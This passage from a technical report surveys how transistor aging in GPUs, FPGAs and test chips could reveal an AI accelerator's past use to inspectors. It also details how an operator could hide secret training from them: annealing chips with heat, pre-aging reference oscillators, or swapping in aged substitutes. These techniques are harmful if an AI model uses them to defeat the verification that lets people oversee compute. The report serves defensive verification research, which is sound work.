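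Some of the error may come from the booking records, because a user can book a board and leave it idle, and the team did not know which programs had run. But the model had the advantage of learning from more than a hundred boards of the same type, from the same testbed and with known histories. An inspector would need a similar collection of accelerators, and operators would own most of those with known histories.

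Even so, an error of 24% without a baseline is surprisingly good, because under the BTI law with n = 0.16 it corresponds to an error of only about 4% in the shift. Averaging over half a million cells probably helps, and so does the short age range, since a chip changes fastest when it is new.

The mix of programs on the testbed made the task harder. For comparison, the team examined seven microcontrollers of another type, which had run a single program at the XFEL for two years. A map of one chip's memory showed where the program's data ended, because cells in the used part had become more consistent at start-up and mostly started as ones. The testbed boards showed no such boundary, because many different programs had used the same cells and blurred each other's traces.

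### Recovering an earlier user's data

If a program keeps the same value in one place on a chip for long enough, the wear can reveal that value. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on FPGAs that Amazon rents by the hour. Amazon wipes the stored data from each FPGA before the next customer gets it, but the wear in the transistors remains.

The attack reads individual wires, each of which passes through a series of transistors across the chip. A wire that carries a 1 for days wears different transistors from one that carries a 0. This wear slightly alters the speed of a 0-to-1 transition along the wire relative to a 1-to-0 transition. The attacker loads a sensor that sends both kinds of transition down the wire and compares their delays.

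A ring oscillator would blur this difference because its frequency depends on the average of the two delays. Sobas and Marc (2023), in *Degradation Measurement and Modelling under Ageing in a 16 nm FinFET FPGA*, found that constant stress could slow one kind of change while speeding up the other. Some delays in the chips they aged grew by more than 2%, but no ring's frequency fell by more than about 1%.

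Drewes and colleagues first held 64 wires on a new board at random values for 200 hours in an oven at 60°C. On wires with a delay of 10,000 picoseconds, the two delays moved apart by 10 to 11 picoseconds, or about 0.1%, in a direction that depended on the stored value. Shorter wires showed proportionally smaller differences. When the team reversed the values, wires that had held a 1 returned to their starting point within 30 to 50 hours, but wires that had held a 0 had not fully recovered after 200 hours.

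On Amazon's FPGAs, the team played both the earlier customer and the attacker. They held the wires at secret values for 200 hours without measuring them, then set every wire to 0 and measured it once an hour for 25 hours. Wires that had held a 1 began to recover while the others changed little, so the team could tell which value each wire had held.

The attack works only under favorable conditions:

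- The value has to stay still for a long time. Drewes and colleagues suggest that users could protect secrets by inverting them every hour or moving them around the chip.
- The attacker has to know which wire carried which bit. That is realistic if the earlier customer used a published design.
- The attacker has to get the same chip while it is still recovering. The team suggests that cloud providers could hold chips back for days or weeks between customers.

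An inspector with physical access might have more time. Drewes and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory attack in which researchers recovered data from an FPGA that had been off for several weeks. But that attack followed 922 hours of stress at high temperature and needed a precise external clock.

Inferring an AI workload from the wear on a GPU or TPU would be much harder. These chips do their arithmetic in shared circuits, and new numbers pass through the same wires on almost every clock cycle. Over a month, each wire carries a mixture of ones and zeros from billions of calculations, so its wear reflects an average. The model's weights also have no fixed location in the arithmetic units. An inspector would not usually know the chip's layout and could not load a sensor onto a chosen wire.

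An FPGA can be an exception, because some designs build a neural network's weights into the circuit and keep them fixed. Drewes and colleagues name such weights as a possible target. A large training run on ordinary accelerators leaves no comparable trace, because it changes the weights at every step.

The results from Amazon's FPGAs are somewhat encouraging for measuring recent use. The FPGAs may have been in service for up to four years, but 200 hours of stress still left a trace, five to ten times smaller than on the new board. If earlier customers had kept the same transistors under steady stress for all four years, the BTI law with n = 0.16 would predict a trace nearly 500 times smaller than on the new board. The actual trace was probably larger because the tested wires had seen little steady stress before. An old chip may therefore contain many transistors that are almost fresh, and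 an inspector could use them to detect new wear if the design gave access to them.

### Why simulated chips age faster

The measured slowdowns are much smaller than those in the simulation by Alnuayri and colleagues, which used a chipmaker's own aging models:

| Chip | How it aged | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 22 nm ring oscillator (Alnuayri and colleagues) | Simulated, always on at 25°C | 5% in two weeks, 24% in three years |
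| 45 nm IBM z196 (Lu and Jenkins) | In customers' servers | Less than 2% in 500 days |
| 40 nm FPGAs at the XFEL (Lanzieri and colleagues) | In service, with some radiation | 3% to 5% in about seven years |
| 16 nm FPGA (Sobas and Marc) | In a laboratory at 25°C and normal voltage | About 0.2% in 11 months |

If the XFEL chips' slowdown followed the BTI law and reached a total of 4%, they had slowed by about 1.7% after two weeks and 3.5% after three years. The simulated ring had slowed about three times as much after two weeks and seven times as much after three years. It slowed by 16.7% in its first year, roughly 80 times as much as the 16-nanometer FPGA did in 11 months.

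Part of the gap comes from comparing different chips. How much aging differs between two processes also depends heavily on the temperature and voltage at which they are compared. Sobas and Marc compared their 16-nanometer FPGA with a 28-nanometer one, using an aging model for each. In these models, the 16-nanometer chip aged ten times more slowly at 25°C and normal voltage, but only 1.5 times more slowly at 115°C and 20% above normal voltage.

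The field studies also miss some early wear. IBM's first readings came after burn-in, and the stored XFEL boards had presumably gone through the same factory tests as the working ones, so comparing the two would not reveal any wear from those tests. Some damage also recovers before a slow instrument can read it. In *Designing Guardbands for Instantaneous Aging Effects*, the threshold shift shrank by 17% between 0.34 and 1 millisecond after the stress ended. This fast recovery accounts for only a small part of the large gap.

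A more important cause is probably that engineers build aging models from short, harsh tests. According to Sobas and Marc, most tests of single transistors last less than three hours, often at about 125°C and sometimes at almost three times the normal voltage. Small errors in a model grow when engineers extrapolate from these conditions to years of normal use. For example, if damage grows as a power of the voltage and the model's exponent is off by one, a prediction from triple the normal voltage will be off by a factor of three. Sobas and Marc add that extreme stress may cause kinds of damage that normal use does not.

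Recovery during operation also affects how much a circuit slows. Sobas and Marc's first model, built from circuits under constant stress, overestimated the slowing of circuits that switched. It matched those circuits only after they added a term for recovery. Sangani, Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues found the same kind of error in a commercial aging model.

The simulation may also overstate HCI. Between two weeks and three years, the simulated slowdown grew roughly as time to the power 0.36, while the fits to real chips gave exponents of 0.174 for the IBM server and about 0.25 for the 16-nanometer FPGA. HCI would produce a steeper curve, and the simulated ring switched continuously for three years. But when Sobas and Marc varied the switching rate from one million to 1.5 billion cycles a second, the wear hardly changed, so they concluded that HCI was not the main cause. If accelerators behave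 the same way, HCI would be a weak signal, and utilization would be harder for inspectors to measure.

None of these studies compares a chipmaker's model with years of service on the same process, so nobody can say how much each cause contributes. A model that exaggerates aging makes a used chip look newer than it is, so an inspector can't assume that the simulated figures are a cautious upper limit. If a model with n = 0.16 overstates the slowdown by a factor of three, a chip that has run for three years will appear to have run for little more than a day.

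The same error would make sensors look far more sensitive than they are. If real chips aged at a third of the simulated rate, the simulated sensor that could detect three days of use would need almost eight years to reach the same shift. Calibrating on accelerators of the same model would avoid the error, and Sobas and Marc's test bench shows that this is feasible even at normal voltage and temperature. It could detect changes of 0.009%, enough to measure the slight aging of a chip at room temperature in under a year.

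## What is known about wear in AI accelerators

No published study seems to have estimated an AI accelerator's past use from its aging. The aging measurements from chips in real service cover mainframe processors, FPGAs and microcontrollers. For GPUs and TPUs, an inspector has only patents, simulations, speed tests and failure records.

The closest work, *GPU Under Pressure* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2025), estimates the stress on a GPU while it runs. It recorded the temperature, energy use, clock speed and instruction counts of a laptop's Nvidia RTX 4060 while the chip ran ten programs for five minutes each. Neural networks heated the chip to as much as 63.2°C, compared with 65.0°C for the stress-test program GPU-burn, but they issued instructions at only about 23% of GPU-burn's rate. At equal voltage, this temperature difference would change the BTI shift by just 2%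 to 4%, so the two workloads would be hard to tell apart from a BTI reading.

### Aging monitors in patents and products

For two decades, Nvidia has been patenting ways to measure chip aging. *Apparatus, system, and method for managing aging of an integrated circuit* (Davies and Kelleher, 2006) describes a block that ages faster than the working circuits and that the chip monitors during normal operation. *System and method for measuring an integrated circuit age* (Ahmadi, George and Satheesh, 2014) uses clock generators instead.

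In *Quantifying Silicon Degradation In An Integrated Circuit*, Kumar, Longnecker and Smith (2014) describe a silicon odometer that could sit in every core of a CPU or GPU. In one version, the stressed ring loses power whenever the chip enters a low-power mode. This would probably help an inspector, because the ring would not be stressed during much of the chip's idle time. They also warn against comparing a ring with its own frequency from the factory, since the factory's tester and the server may supply slightly different voltages. A baseline should therefore include the difference in frequency between the odometer's two rings, which this error barely affects.

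*Degradation detector and method of detecting the aging of an integrated circuit* (Smith, Felix and colleagues, 2016) uses three ring oscillators. One has no power, one has power but doesn't switch, and one oscillates all the time. Comparing them separates BTI from wear caused by switching, but only if BTI slows the two powered rings equally, and it may not. Software could take the reading through JTAG, a standard interface for testing chips.

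A patent doesn't show that Nvidia built the circuit or which GPUs contain it. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an anonymous compilation, quotes a reliability physicist at the research institute imec who believes that chips like Nvidia's have aging monitors. This evidence is secondhand and doesn't identify specific GPU models, so an inspector would have to ask the manufacturer whether a particular GPU has a monitor.

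There is better evidence of monitors from the company proteanTecs, which measure how much time real signal paths have to spare. *Ensuring AI Reliability*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes the product, describes its use on millions of paths in an unnamed 5-nanometer data-center chip. Measuring real paths avoids the main weakness of an odometer, which measures only its own ring oscillator. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, proteanTecs' Evelyn Landman describes checking whether a server chip has degraded as much as expected after three years. An inspector would instead use the degradation to estimate how many years the chip had been used.

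Nvidia also sells a service, Fleet Intelligence, that measures use directly. It tracks Nvidia GPUs' utilization, power spikes, hotspots and errors, and the utilization data, if not falsified, would be far more precise than any wear reading. But customers choose whether to install the service, so an operator that wanted to hide how much it had used its GPUs could decline. The service can also confirm cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and its configuration unaltered, though Nvidia offers this only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not for the older Hopper.

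### How voltage adjustment hides aging

A processor typically has a table of the voltage it needs at each clock speed. An aged chip needs more voltage to keep up the same speed, so makers commonly add a margin. According to Kumar and colleagues, chips without an aging monitor typically run from the first day at the voltages they will need at the end of their lives, which wastes power for years. With a fixed margin, the voltage at a given clock speed never changes, so the voltage setting shows no trace of aging, but the inspector has one fewer unknown.

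The alternative is adaptive voltage scaling, which raises the voltage as the chip ages. In the accelerator that Xie and colleagues simulated, the controller raises the supply from 0.90 to 1.02 volts over ten years, in twelve steps of 10 millivolts. A user would see the same clock speed and get the same answers throughout, but the voltage setting and power use both rise as the chip wears, so either can serve as a record of wear. Averaged over the ten years, the accelerator draws 21% more power than it would at a constant 0.90 volts.

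This record is coarse because twelve steps in ten years average one every ten months, so two months of secret use could easily leave the setting unchanged. The first step may also come late, because in the simulation the slowest signal path has to slow by 3.8% before it occurs. The FPGAs at the European XFEL took about seven years to slow by 3% to 5%. If accelerators age as slowly, the controller might make one adjustment, or none, before the operator retires the chip.

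Xie and colleagues propose a change that would erase even more of the evidence of wear. Neural networks tolerate occasional arithmetic errors, so the proposed controller allows a few before it raises the voltage. In their test on the language model Llama-3-8B, six of the model's nine components then needed no voltage increase in ten years.

Reading the voltage may be difficult too. Esposito and colleagues inferred voltage changes from the clock speed because they couldn't measure voltage at the system level. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the voltage table could be stored in the computer's memory or on its disk, where an operator could presumably edit it. An inspector would do better to fix the clock speed and measure the supply voltage on the circuit board.

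### How accelerators differ from the chips studied so far

BTI persists in both FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors, as Lanzieri and colleagues note, but estimates of its size vary widely. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* puts the threshold shift in a 14-nanometer FinFET process at about 50 millivolts after ten years. With that study's 0.8-volt supply and a threshold of 0.3 volts, this shift would slow a circuit by about 10%. The 16-nanometer FPGA that Sobas and Marc kept at room temperature slowed by about 0.2% in 11 months, and their time exponent of about 0.25 implies a slowdown of only 0.4% after ten years. An accelerator runs hotter than that FPGA did, so its slowdown probably lies between these two ten-year estimates.

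Self-heating should make the record of wear stronger and tie it more closely to use. A FinFET's thin channel has little silicon through which heat can escape. Rangarajan, Knechtel and colleagues simulated 7-nanometer FinFETs in *A Novel Attack Mode on Advanced Technology Nodes Exploiting Transistor Self-Heating* (2022). The channels warmed by 60 to 70°C in transistors with one fin and by about 180 to 200°C in those with three. In their model, a threshold shift of 80 millivolts takes about five months with self-heating and more than ten years without it. The heat comes from current, which flows mainly while a transistor switches, so busy circuits should age faster than idle ones.

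How much faster is uncertain, because the simulated temperatures probably overstate the heating in ordinary logic. The channel's temperature responds over about 100 nanoseconds. In the accelerator that Xie and colleagues simulated, a typical logic gate toggled only once every 180 to 270 nanoseconds, which leaves the channel time to cool between toggles.

The extra heat from high power density makes the record of wear stronger, but also noisier. A rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell servers draws 120 kilowatts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Aging Becoming Key Factor In Data Center Economics*. In the same article, Marc Swinnen of the design-software company Ansys says designers struggle to predict how active each part of a chip will be, and so how fast it will age. That makes it hard to estimate the whole chip's wear from a single odometer.

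If liquid cooling keeps chips cooler and at a steadier temperature, the aging laws imply that the chips would wear less, but also that an inspector could convert the wear into time more accurately. If the cooling system kept the error in the assumed temperature to two degrees at around 60°C, the estimated time would be off by 9% to 30%, compared with at least 50% for an error of ten degrees.

Accelerators also have much of their memory in stacks of chips beside the processor. Steven Woo of the chip company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering that memory loses its charge faster when it is hot. Many memory chips now correct errors internally without reporting them. Error counts therefore depend on the present temperature and omit many errors, which makes them a noisy record of past use.

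Changes in voltage and clock speed might help an inspector more than any of these features. Many chips lower both under light load, and BTI is so sensitive to voltage that these idle hours might add very little wear. If a GPU drops from 0.90 to 0.75 volts when idle, the exponents that Kerber measured on 14-nanometer ring oscillators imply that one hour at the higher voltage causes as much wear as 237 hours at the lower one, so a year of idling would cause about as much wear as a day and a half of work. (Other exponents within Kerber's usual ranges put the ratio anywhere from 13 to about 1,500.) Wear from BTI on such a chip would mostly reflect busy hours, which it can't do at constant voltage.

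The heaviest work may not happen at the highest voltage. A GPU lowers its clock and voltage when it reaches its temperature or power limit, so a large training run could cause less BTI per hour than a lighter job. Correcting for this would require a detailed voltage history, which the operator would usually have to provide.

### How much identical GPUs differ

Without a baseline, an inspector could only compare an accelerator with others of the same model, and these differ considerably for reasons unrelated to use. *PRISM* (2025) measured more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production clusters, from the V100 to the H200. *GEM* (2026) compared chips from three makers as they ran language models.

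| Chips | What differed | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s (*PRISM*) | Clock speed during matrix multiplication | 500 megahertz |
| Nvidia A100s (*PRISM*) | Power during matrix multiplication | 140 watts |
| Nvidia L40s (*GEM*) | Speed on language models | 15.86% |
| Amazon Trainium chips (*GEM*) | Speed on language models | 1.44% |
| One typical GPU, run 1,000 times (*PRISM*) | Time for the same task | 0.98% to 6.46%, depending on the task |

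AMD's MI300X fell between the L40 and Trainium. If an L40 slowed by 4% over seven years, as the XFEL's FPGAs may have done, that slowdown would be a quarter of the spread between L40s.

Much of this spread comes from manufacturing. Process variation changes each chip's maximum clock speed and leakage current, and *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that frequency scaling turns these into differences in performance. *GEM* adds that a GPU's clock speed depends on where it sits and how well its cooling works. An inspector could remove the variation due to position and cooling by testing every chip in the same slot.

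*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) summarizes a study by Sinha and colleagues of GPUs in five clusters, where the most compute-intensive programs varied most in speed because of how GPUs manage power. Users who asked for four GPUs would get a slower one 22% to 50% of the time, depending on the cluster. The variation is also growing as transistors shrink.

A baseline would help because at least some of these differences persist. In *GEM*, the same GPUs were fastest and slowest whatever the batch size (the amount of work they handled at once). Such persistent differences might also expose a swapped chip. Even so, a later drop in speed would be weak evidence of use. *Guard* (2026), which describes how to find slow machines in large training clusters, names overheating and unstable power as primary causes of lost GPU performance. Component aging is only one of the other causes.

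Aging could make a GPU slightly faster. An aged chip leaks less current, so at fixed voltages it draws a little less power. If a power limit determines its clock speed, it can run a little faster than when it was new. But if its controller has raised the voltage to compensate for aging, it draws more power and has to run slower. An inspector would need to know how the maker compensates for aging before deciding whether a change in speed is evidence of use.

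### Failures as a sign of wear

Failure records are cruder evidence, but they cover accelerators in real service. The best-known recent figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 30.1% of them from GPU faults and 17.2% from the GPUs' stacked memory. If each of those faults had struck a different GPU, about 9% of the GPUs would fail in a year at that rate. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because an interrupted job doesn't always mean a dead chip.

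Few of these failures look like transistor aging. A GPU whose transistors have slowed too far may give wrong answers without warning, a failure called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that it caused only six interruptions in the 54 days and that such errors usually result from hidden hardware defects. Meta (2025) also says that silicon defects often cause them.

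Because of the guard band, a healthy chip should seldom fail from aging before its owner replaces it. Many other parts can break, including power supplies and cables. Bursts of work also heat and cool the chip repeatedly, which stresses it and can crack the solder joints.

*SDCs in the Wild*, a study of 23 defective GPUs from a large production cluster, gives aging a bigger role. It finds that silent errors often appear later in a GPU's life because of aging, and that standard tests miss more than 60% of defective devices. The two accounts may be compatible. If a manufacturing defect leaves one signal path with almost no timing margin, slight aging could be enough to cause errors. The date of the failure would then depend more on the size of the defect than on the hours of use, so an inspector could infer almost nothing about past use from one broken GPU.

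Failures across a whole fleet might be more useful. Suppose an operator says 4,000 accelerators sat without power for five months. At the rate implied by the Llama 3 figures, 4,000 GPUs in constant training would have about 150 faults in that time, while unpowered ones should have almost none. The operator could leave the faults out of its own records, but a manufacturer might notice many GPUs being returned from a supposedly idle data center. An operator with enough spares could avoid returning any, so a lack of returns would be only weak evidence that the GPUs were idle.

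The largest historical case is Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reports that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, citing a study by Ostrouchov and colleagues. This is probably the average age of the GPUs that failed. It can't be the average life of all Titan's GPUs, because they accumulated about 130,000 GPU-years of service in nearly seven years, and an average life of 2.8 years would mean some 47,000 failures. Esposito and colleagues put the number of GPUs replaced at 9,500.

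A fault in the original hardware seems a more likely reason for replacing the GPUs than premature aging, the explanation Esposito and colleagues give. According to *GATE*, the replacements that Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, often more than three years, though that figure is presumably a projection because Titan closed in 2019. Ordinary transistor aging should have worn out the replacements just as fast, since they did the same work in the same machine.

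### Claims about GPU lifespan

Much of the public argument about how long GPUs last is about money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* questions whether companies should spread the cost of a GPU over five or six years when it may stay competitive at the frontier for only one or two. Its evidence is prices, such as the fall in H100 rental rates from more than $8 an hour to around $2.50. An H100 can lose most of its value with hardly any physical wear.

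Operators also replace GPUs for reasons other than wear. Hewage and colleagues point out that a new generation of GPUs brings large performance gains, unlike a new generation of the CPUs that work alongside them. Neil Hand of Siemens EDA, another design-software company, says in Semiconductor Engineering that data-center managers discard machines after three years because they can't risk a breakdown. Hand is describing a policy and gives no failure data to support it. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* also repeats an estimate, which it attributes to a Google data-center architect, that GPUs last one to three years at 60% to 70% utilization, but it gives no supporting measurements.

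If operators do retire working GPUs after a few years, researchers could use them to test whether wear can reveal past use. A few hundred GPUs of one model, with reliable logs of their voltage, temperature and utilization, would be enough for a first test.

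## Tests of concealment: heating, pre-aging and swapping chips

None of the chips measured so far came from an owner trying to fake their wear. Such an operator could heat a chip to undo the damage, deliberately age part of it to spoil the comparison, or give the inspector a different chip. Researchers have studied versions of all three tricks on small test chips, on FPGAs and in simulation, mostly with counterfeiters in mind. Nobody seems to have published a test on an AI accelerator.

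### What heat removes

The 28-nanometer ring oscillators that Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues stressed and rested at imec in 2022 also show how much wear heat can remove. The team had aged them at up to 2.4 volts, against a normal supply of 0.9. At the highest voltage, rings that stayed still took only BTI damage and slowed by about 30%. Rings that oscillated took HCI damage as well and slowed by about 40%. After the rest, the team heated the rings in stages. The following shares of the slowdown remained:

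| Treatment | BTI damage only | BTI and HCI damage |
|---|---|---|
| Rest at room temperature | 81% | 89% |
| Heating to 200°C | 22% | 25% |
| Longer heating at 200°C | 18% | 20% |
| Heating to 300°C | 10% | 3% |

Extra time at 200°C made little difference, so temperature mattered more than duration. The strongest heating removed all of the slowdown in rings aged at 1.8 volts and left them slightly faster than when new.

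Under the BTI law with an exponent of 0.16, removing half of the slowdown makes a year of use look like about five days. An operator would rarely need to remove that much. Hiding two months of secret use on a chip that had already run for a year would require removing only about 2.4% of the slowdown.

Heating that removes too much wear would give the operator away. Most accelerators in a data center have some declared service, and a chip with two declared years and almost no wear is suspicious even if it has no special sensor. A chip is also suspicious if its reading has dropped since the last inspection by more than ordinary recovery can explain. Strong heating therefore suits a chip that has supposedly never run. On any other chip, the operator has to stop at the right amount of wear, which is easier if the operator can also read the odometer.

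### Oscillators aged at the factory

To detect heating, the imec team uses a second set of oscillators, which the manufacturer deliberately ages heavily. These then receive power only during measurement, so they slowly recover while the ordinary oscillators wear. Heat speeds up recovery in both sets. If a chip looks new but its factory-aged oscillators have also lost most of their damage, somebody has probably heated it. The inspector then knows not to trust the ordinary reading, although the earlier evidence of wear is gone.

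Comparing the two kinds of damage might also show how hot the chip got and for how long, much as it can separate the length of use from the conditions of use. In the 2022 experiment, the rings with BTI damage alone recovered more than the others at room temperature and less at 300°C. The method needs this kind of difference, but after the longer heating at 200°C, the two groups had 18% and 20% of their slowdown left, which is too similar to reveal much. The imec team's caveat that BTI and HCI may be too alike for accurate estimates applies here too, but the team argues that the factory-aged rings would still show that the chip had been heated.

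The difference was larger on their next chip, described in *An In-Depth Study of Ring Oscillator Reliability under Accelerated Degradation and Annealing* (Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024). It included a ring called True-HCD, which takes almost pure HCI damage because a steady current flows through its transistors during stress. The team aged and heated 286 oscillators at temperatures from 25°C to 325°C. Heat could remove more than 95% of the damage from ordinary rings, however hard the team had stressed them, but it removed at most about 30% from the most heavily stressed True-HCD rings.

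The True-HCD ring is also sensitive, slowing by about 0.2% in 50 minutes at the normal 0.9 volts. But a steady current causes its damage, so a version that wears during service would measure power-on time rather than utilization.

The scheme may be vulnerable to mild heat. Ordinary rings that were only lightly worn, at 1.2 volts, regained more than 45% of their lost speed at room temperature and all of it above 150°C. Heavily stressed rings hardly recovered at low temperatures. So an operator might be able to erase just the last two months of wear with heat that barely affected the factory-aged rings. Aging those rings to several different levels at the factory should help, because rings stressed at different voltages recovered at different rates in the team's tests.

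The heat from soldering a chip to its board can also trigger the tamper warning, so the manufacturer would have to record the factory-aged rings again after assembly. A later repair could trigger it too, and a dishonest operator could blame the warning on a repair that never happened.

Years of warm operation also cause some recovery, so an inspector needs to know how much is normal. The imec team measured recovery for up to 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) and extrapolated the trend to ten years, a period about 30,000 times longer. They also suggest using this slow recovery to estimate a chip's age. Before relying on the trend to judge normal recovery or estimate age, an inspector would want data from chips that had spent years at an accelerator's working temperature.

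### Is hot-carrier damage permanent?

Some researchers prefer to base the sensor on damage that lasts. *Detection of Fraudulently Recycled Integrated Circuits* (Dimopoulos, 2025), a University of Victoria dissertation, uses HCI for this reason. Its sensor produces a steady current on one of the chip's existing pins, so an inspector could measure the current with a meter instead of relying on the operator's software.

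The Victoria sensor works on batches rather than single chips. In simulations of a 65-nanometer process, a random sample of 130 chips was enough to identify a used batch, with a 1% risk of wrongly classifying a new batch as used. *A small tamper-resistant anti-recycling IC sensor with a reused I/O interface*, a preprint about the same kind of sensor, gives a sample size of 60 and describes the HCI changes as "near-permanent". But the dissertation acknowledges that heat can partly reverse HCI damage, and cites a study suggesting that heating unpowered chips in an oven is enough to do this.

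*A High Reliability PUF Using Hot Carrier Injection Based Response Reinforcement*, by Bhargava and Mai at Carnegie Mellon, uses deliberate HCI damage to make a chip's fingerprint more repeatable. The fingerprint comes from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing differences, and the damage enlarges those differences. *A Physical Unclonable Function Leveraging Hot Carrier Injection Aging* (2023) applies the same idea to a test array in Intel 4, a recent FinFET process, and reports an error rate near zero. Manufacturers can therefore produce useful HCI damage on purpose in a process much closer to an accelerator's than imec's 28-nanometer process is.

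Severe damage survives heating better than light damage. In the 2024 imec tests, the 30% limit applied only to True-HCD rings stressed at 2.4 volts. Heat removed about 65% of the slowdown from rings stressed at 1.8 volts and practically all of it from those stressed at 1.2 volts or below. A heavy mark made at the factory would therefore mostly survive heating. The wear an inspector wants to measure comes from normal voltages, so it probably resembles the light damage that heat erased. But imec's stress lasted only 50 minutes, and years at normal voltage may leave damage that is harder to remove.

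### Could an accelerator survive the oven?

The imec experiments used bare test chips, but a data-center accelerator is a package in which solder joins a large processor and several stacks of memory to a common base. Common lead-free solder melts at about 220°C, so heating to 300°C would melt many of the joints. Chips survive brief heating above the solder's melting point when a factory solders them to a board, but prolonged heating at such temperatures would be far riskier.

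The lower temperatures are more worrying for an inspector. At 200°C the solder stays solid, and imec's lightly worn rings recovered completely above 150°C. But heating still strains the joints, because the parts of the package expand by different amounts, and it might permanently damage some memory cells. No published test shows how many accelerators would still work afterwards. Gentler heating over a longer time might not achieve much, since *On Power-Off Temperature Attacks Potential Against Security Sensors* reports that weeks of heating changed ring oscillators by only a small but observable amount.

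Heating only the processor would spare the memory. The imec team did something similar with heaters built in among the oscillators, but an ordinary accelerator presumably lacks such heaters.

An operator would also have to treat every chip that the inspector might examine. If the treatment caused 5% of 4,000 accelerators to fail, the operator would have to replace 200 chips and explain the failures. That might deter a company, but a government hiding a large training run could well accept the loss.

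### Aging the reference oscillator

An operator can also make a chip look newer without removing any wear, by slowing the odometer's reference oscillator. The 2024 imec paper calls on-chip references easy to attack for this reason, and its design omits them.

A short attack would be enough, since under the BTI law a new ring undergoes 39% of its first year's slowdown on its first day. If a chip has run for a year and its reference ring then runs for one day under the same conditions, the difference between the rings shrinks by 39%, and the year of use looks like about 17 days.

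Roy, Chen and Forte address this weakness in *Self-contained LDO Odometer to Detect Recycled Counterfeit AMS Chips*, which describes a sensor that measures wear in a chip's voltage regulator. An earlier version had a separate external pin for the reference, so an attacker could switch on the reference and age it alone. The new design has a single pin that switches on both halves for a measurement. This protection makes the sensor somewhat less sensitive. In a 45-nanometer simulation, the new sensor detected 98% of chips with two months of use, with no false alarms, while the earlier version reached similar accuracy after about ten days.

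Switching both halves on together would protect a pair of ring oscillators less well. If the operator leaves a year-old chip in measurement mode for a day, the stressed ring hardly changes, but the reference again accumulates 39% of a year's slowdown. The circuit therefore needs a hard limit on how long the reference can run that the operator cannot change.

A factory record of the reference's own frequency would, in principle, expose the attack. But if a year of use slows a ring by 1%, the aged reference has slowed by only 0.39%, and on IBM's prototype odometer a supply error of about 4 millivolts would be enough to hide that. A spare reference that stays disconnected until the inspection would give a cleaner test. It would share the suspect reference's supply and temperature, so any new difference between their frequencies would point to tampering.

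### Aging a chip before its baseline

If the inspector takes the first measurement after the operator has had the chip for a while, the operator can wear it down beforehand. Later use then adds little, as it does after burn-in at the factory, but the effect is larger. The following table gives the slowdown that a year of use adds after the baseline, as a share of what it would add to a new chip. It assumes exponents of 0.16 for BTI and 0.4 for HCI:

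| Wear before the baseline | BTI added by a year of use | HCI added by a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 34% | 66% |
| 1 year | 12% | 32% |
| 5 years | 4% | 14% |
| 10 years | 2% | 10% |

The best defense is a baseline that the manufacturer measures before the operator receives the chip. Any wear the operator adds then counts as use, which the operator has to account for. The factory must also avoid adding hidden wear. Dimopoulos describes a family of sensors that can keep both the stressed and the reference oscillator off during burn-in, so that neither ages.

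For accelerators already in service, inspectors could only measure a baseline after the chips had been used. If a chip contains an odometer with an unstressed reference ring, the first reading shows how much the stressed ring has slowed relative to it. The inspector should compare that slowdown with the chip's declared history instead of assuming zero wear at the first visit. Without a reference ring or a factory record, heavy early wear would be hard to distinguish from a chip that was simply slow when it was made.

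Reading HCI as well as BTI helps because, as the table shows, the HCI reading still responds to new use after the BTI reading has nearly stopped changing. Comparing the two readings may also reveal that somebody aged the chip quickly. In imec's tests, moderate stress slowed ordinary rings more when they stayed still than when they oscillated. At the highest voltages and longest stress times, the oscillating rings slowed more, by about ten percentage points. A chip with this second pattern has probably run well above its normal voltage.

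The same technology can detect a related abuse, running chips faster than their rated speed. *Demonstration of Chip Overclock Detection by Employing Tamper-Aware Odometer Technology* (Diaz Fortuny, Saraza Canflanca and colleagues, 2024) showed this. Newer odometers that track two aging mechanisms may also be cheaper to build. *A Ring-Oscillator-based Odometer to Unveil the Actual IC Usage Time* (De los Santos-Prieto, Diaz Fortuny and colleagues, 2025) presents a single ring oscillator that provides data on both mechanisms, where earlier designs needed a separate circuit for each.

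None of this detects an operator who ages chips at normal voltage, although producing five years of wear that way takes five years. A large operator may not need to pre-age any chips, because it could run the secret work on its oldest accelerators, which have already gone through their fastest aging in declared service.

### Aging a substitute

Suppose an operator has been training a forbidden model on a rack of accelerators since March, but says the rack has been idle since then, after two years of normal service. Shortly before the inspection, the operator could replace the accelerators with others of the same type that it has aged to match the declared two years.

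If the operator aged the substitutes quickly at high voltage, the balance between BTI and HCI might be wrong. But the operator could instead borrow accelerators that had run for two years and then stood idle. Their wear would be genuine, so every odometer reading would support the false declaration. The inspector can expose the swap only by showing that the chips are not the declared ones.

CPS-VO's *SaTC*, a summary of a Carnegie Mellon project on counterfeit chips that ran from 2014 to 2017, proposes giving each chip both a secure odometer and the equivalent of a car's vehicle identification number.

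A number or secret key stored in a chip may not be secure enough to stop a government from faking the chip's identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that an adversary with physical access might extract the keys that Nvidia's GPUs use to identify themselves, then use them to pass off another GPU as the missing one. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its manufacturing differences instead.

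### Recognizing a chip

A real, though innocent, substitution happened among the FPGAs at the European XFEL. Between two rounds of measurements six months apart, staff replaced one board with another that had been used at a different facility. Lanzieri and colleagues compared the new board's ring oscillators with the old board's record and found a median difference of 11.24%, against a usual drift of about 0.05%. The replacement scored −1,072 on a scale where scores beyond ±3.5 count as outliers.

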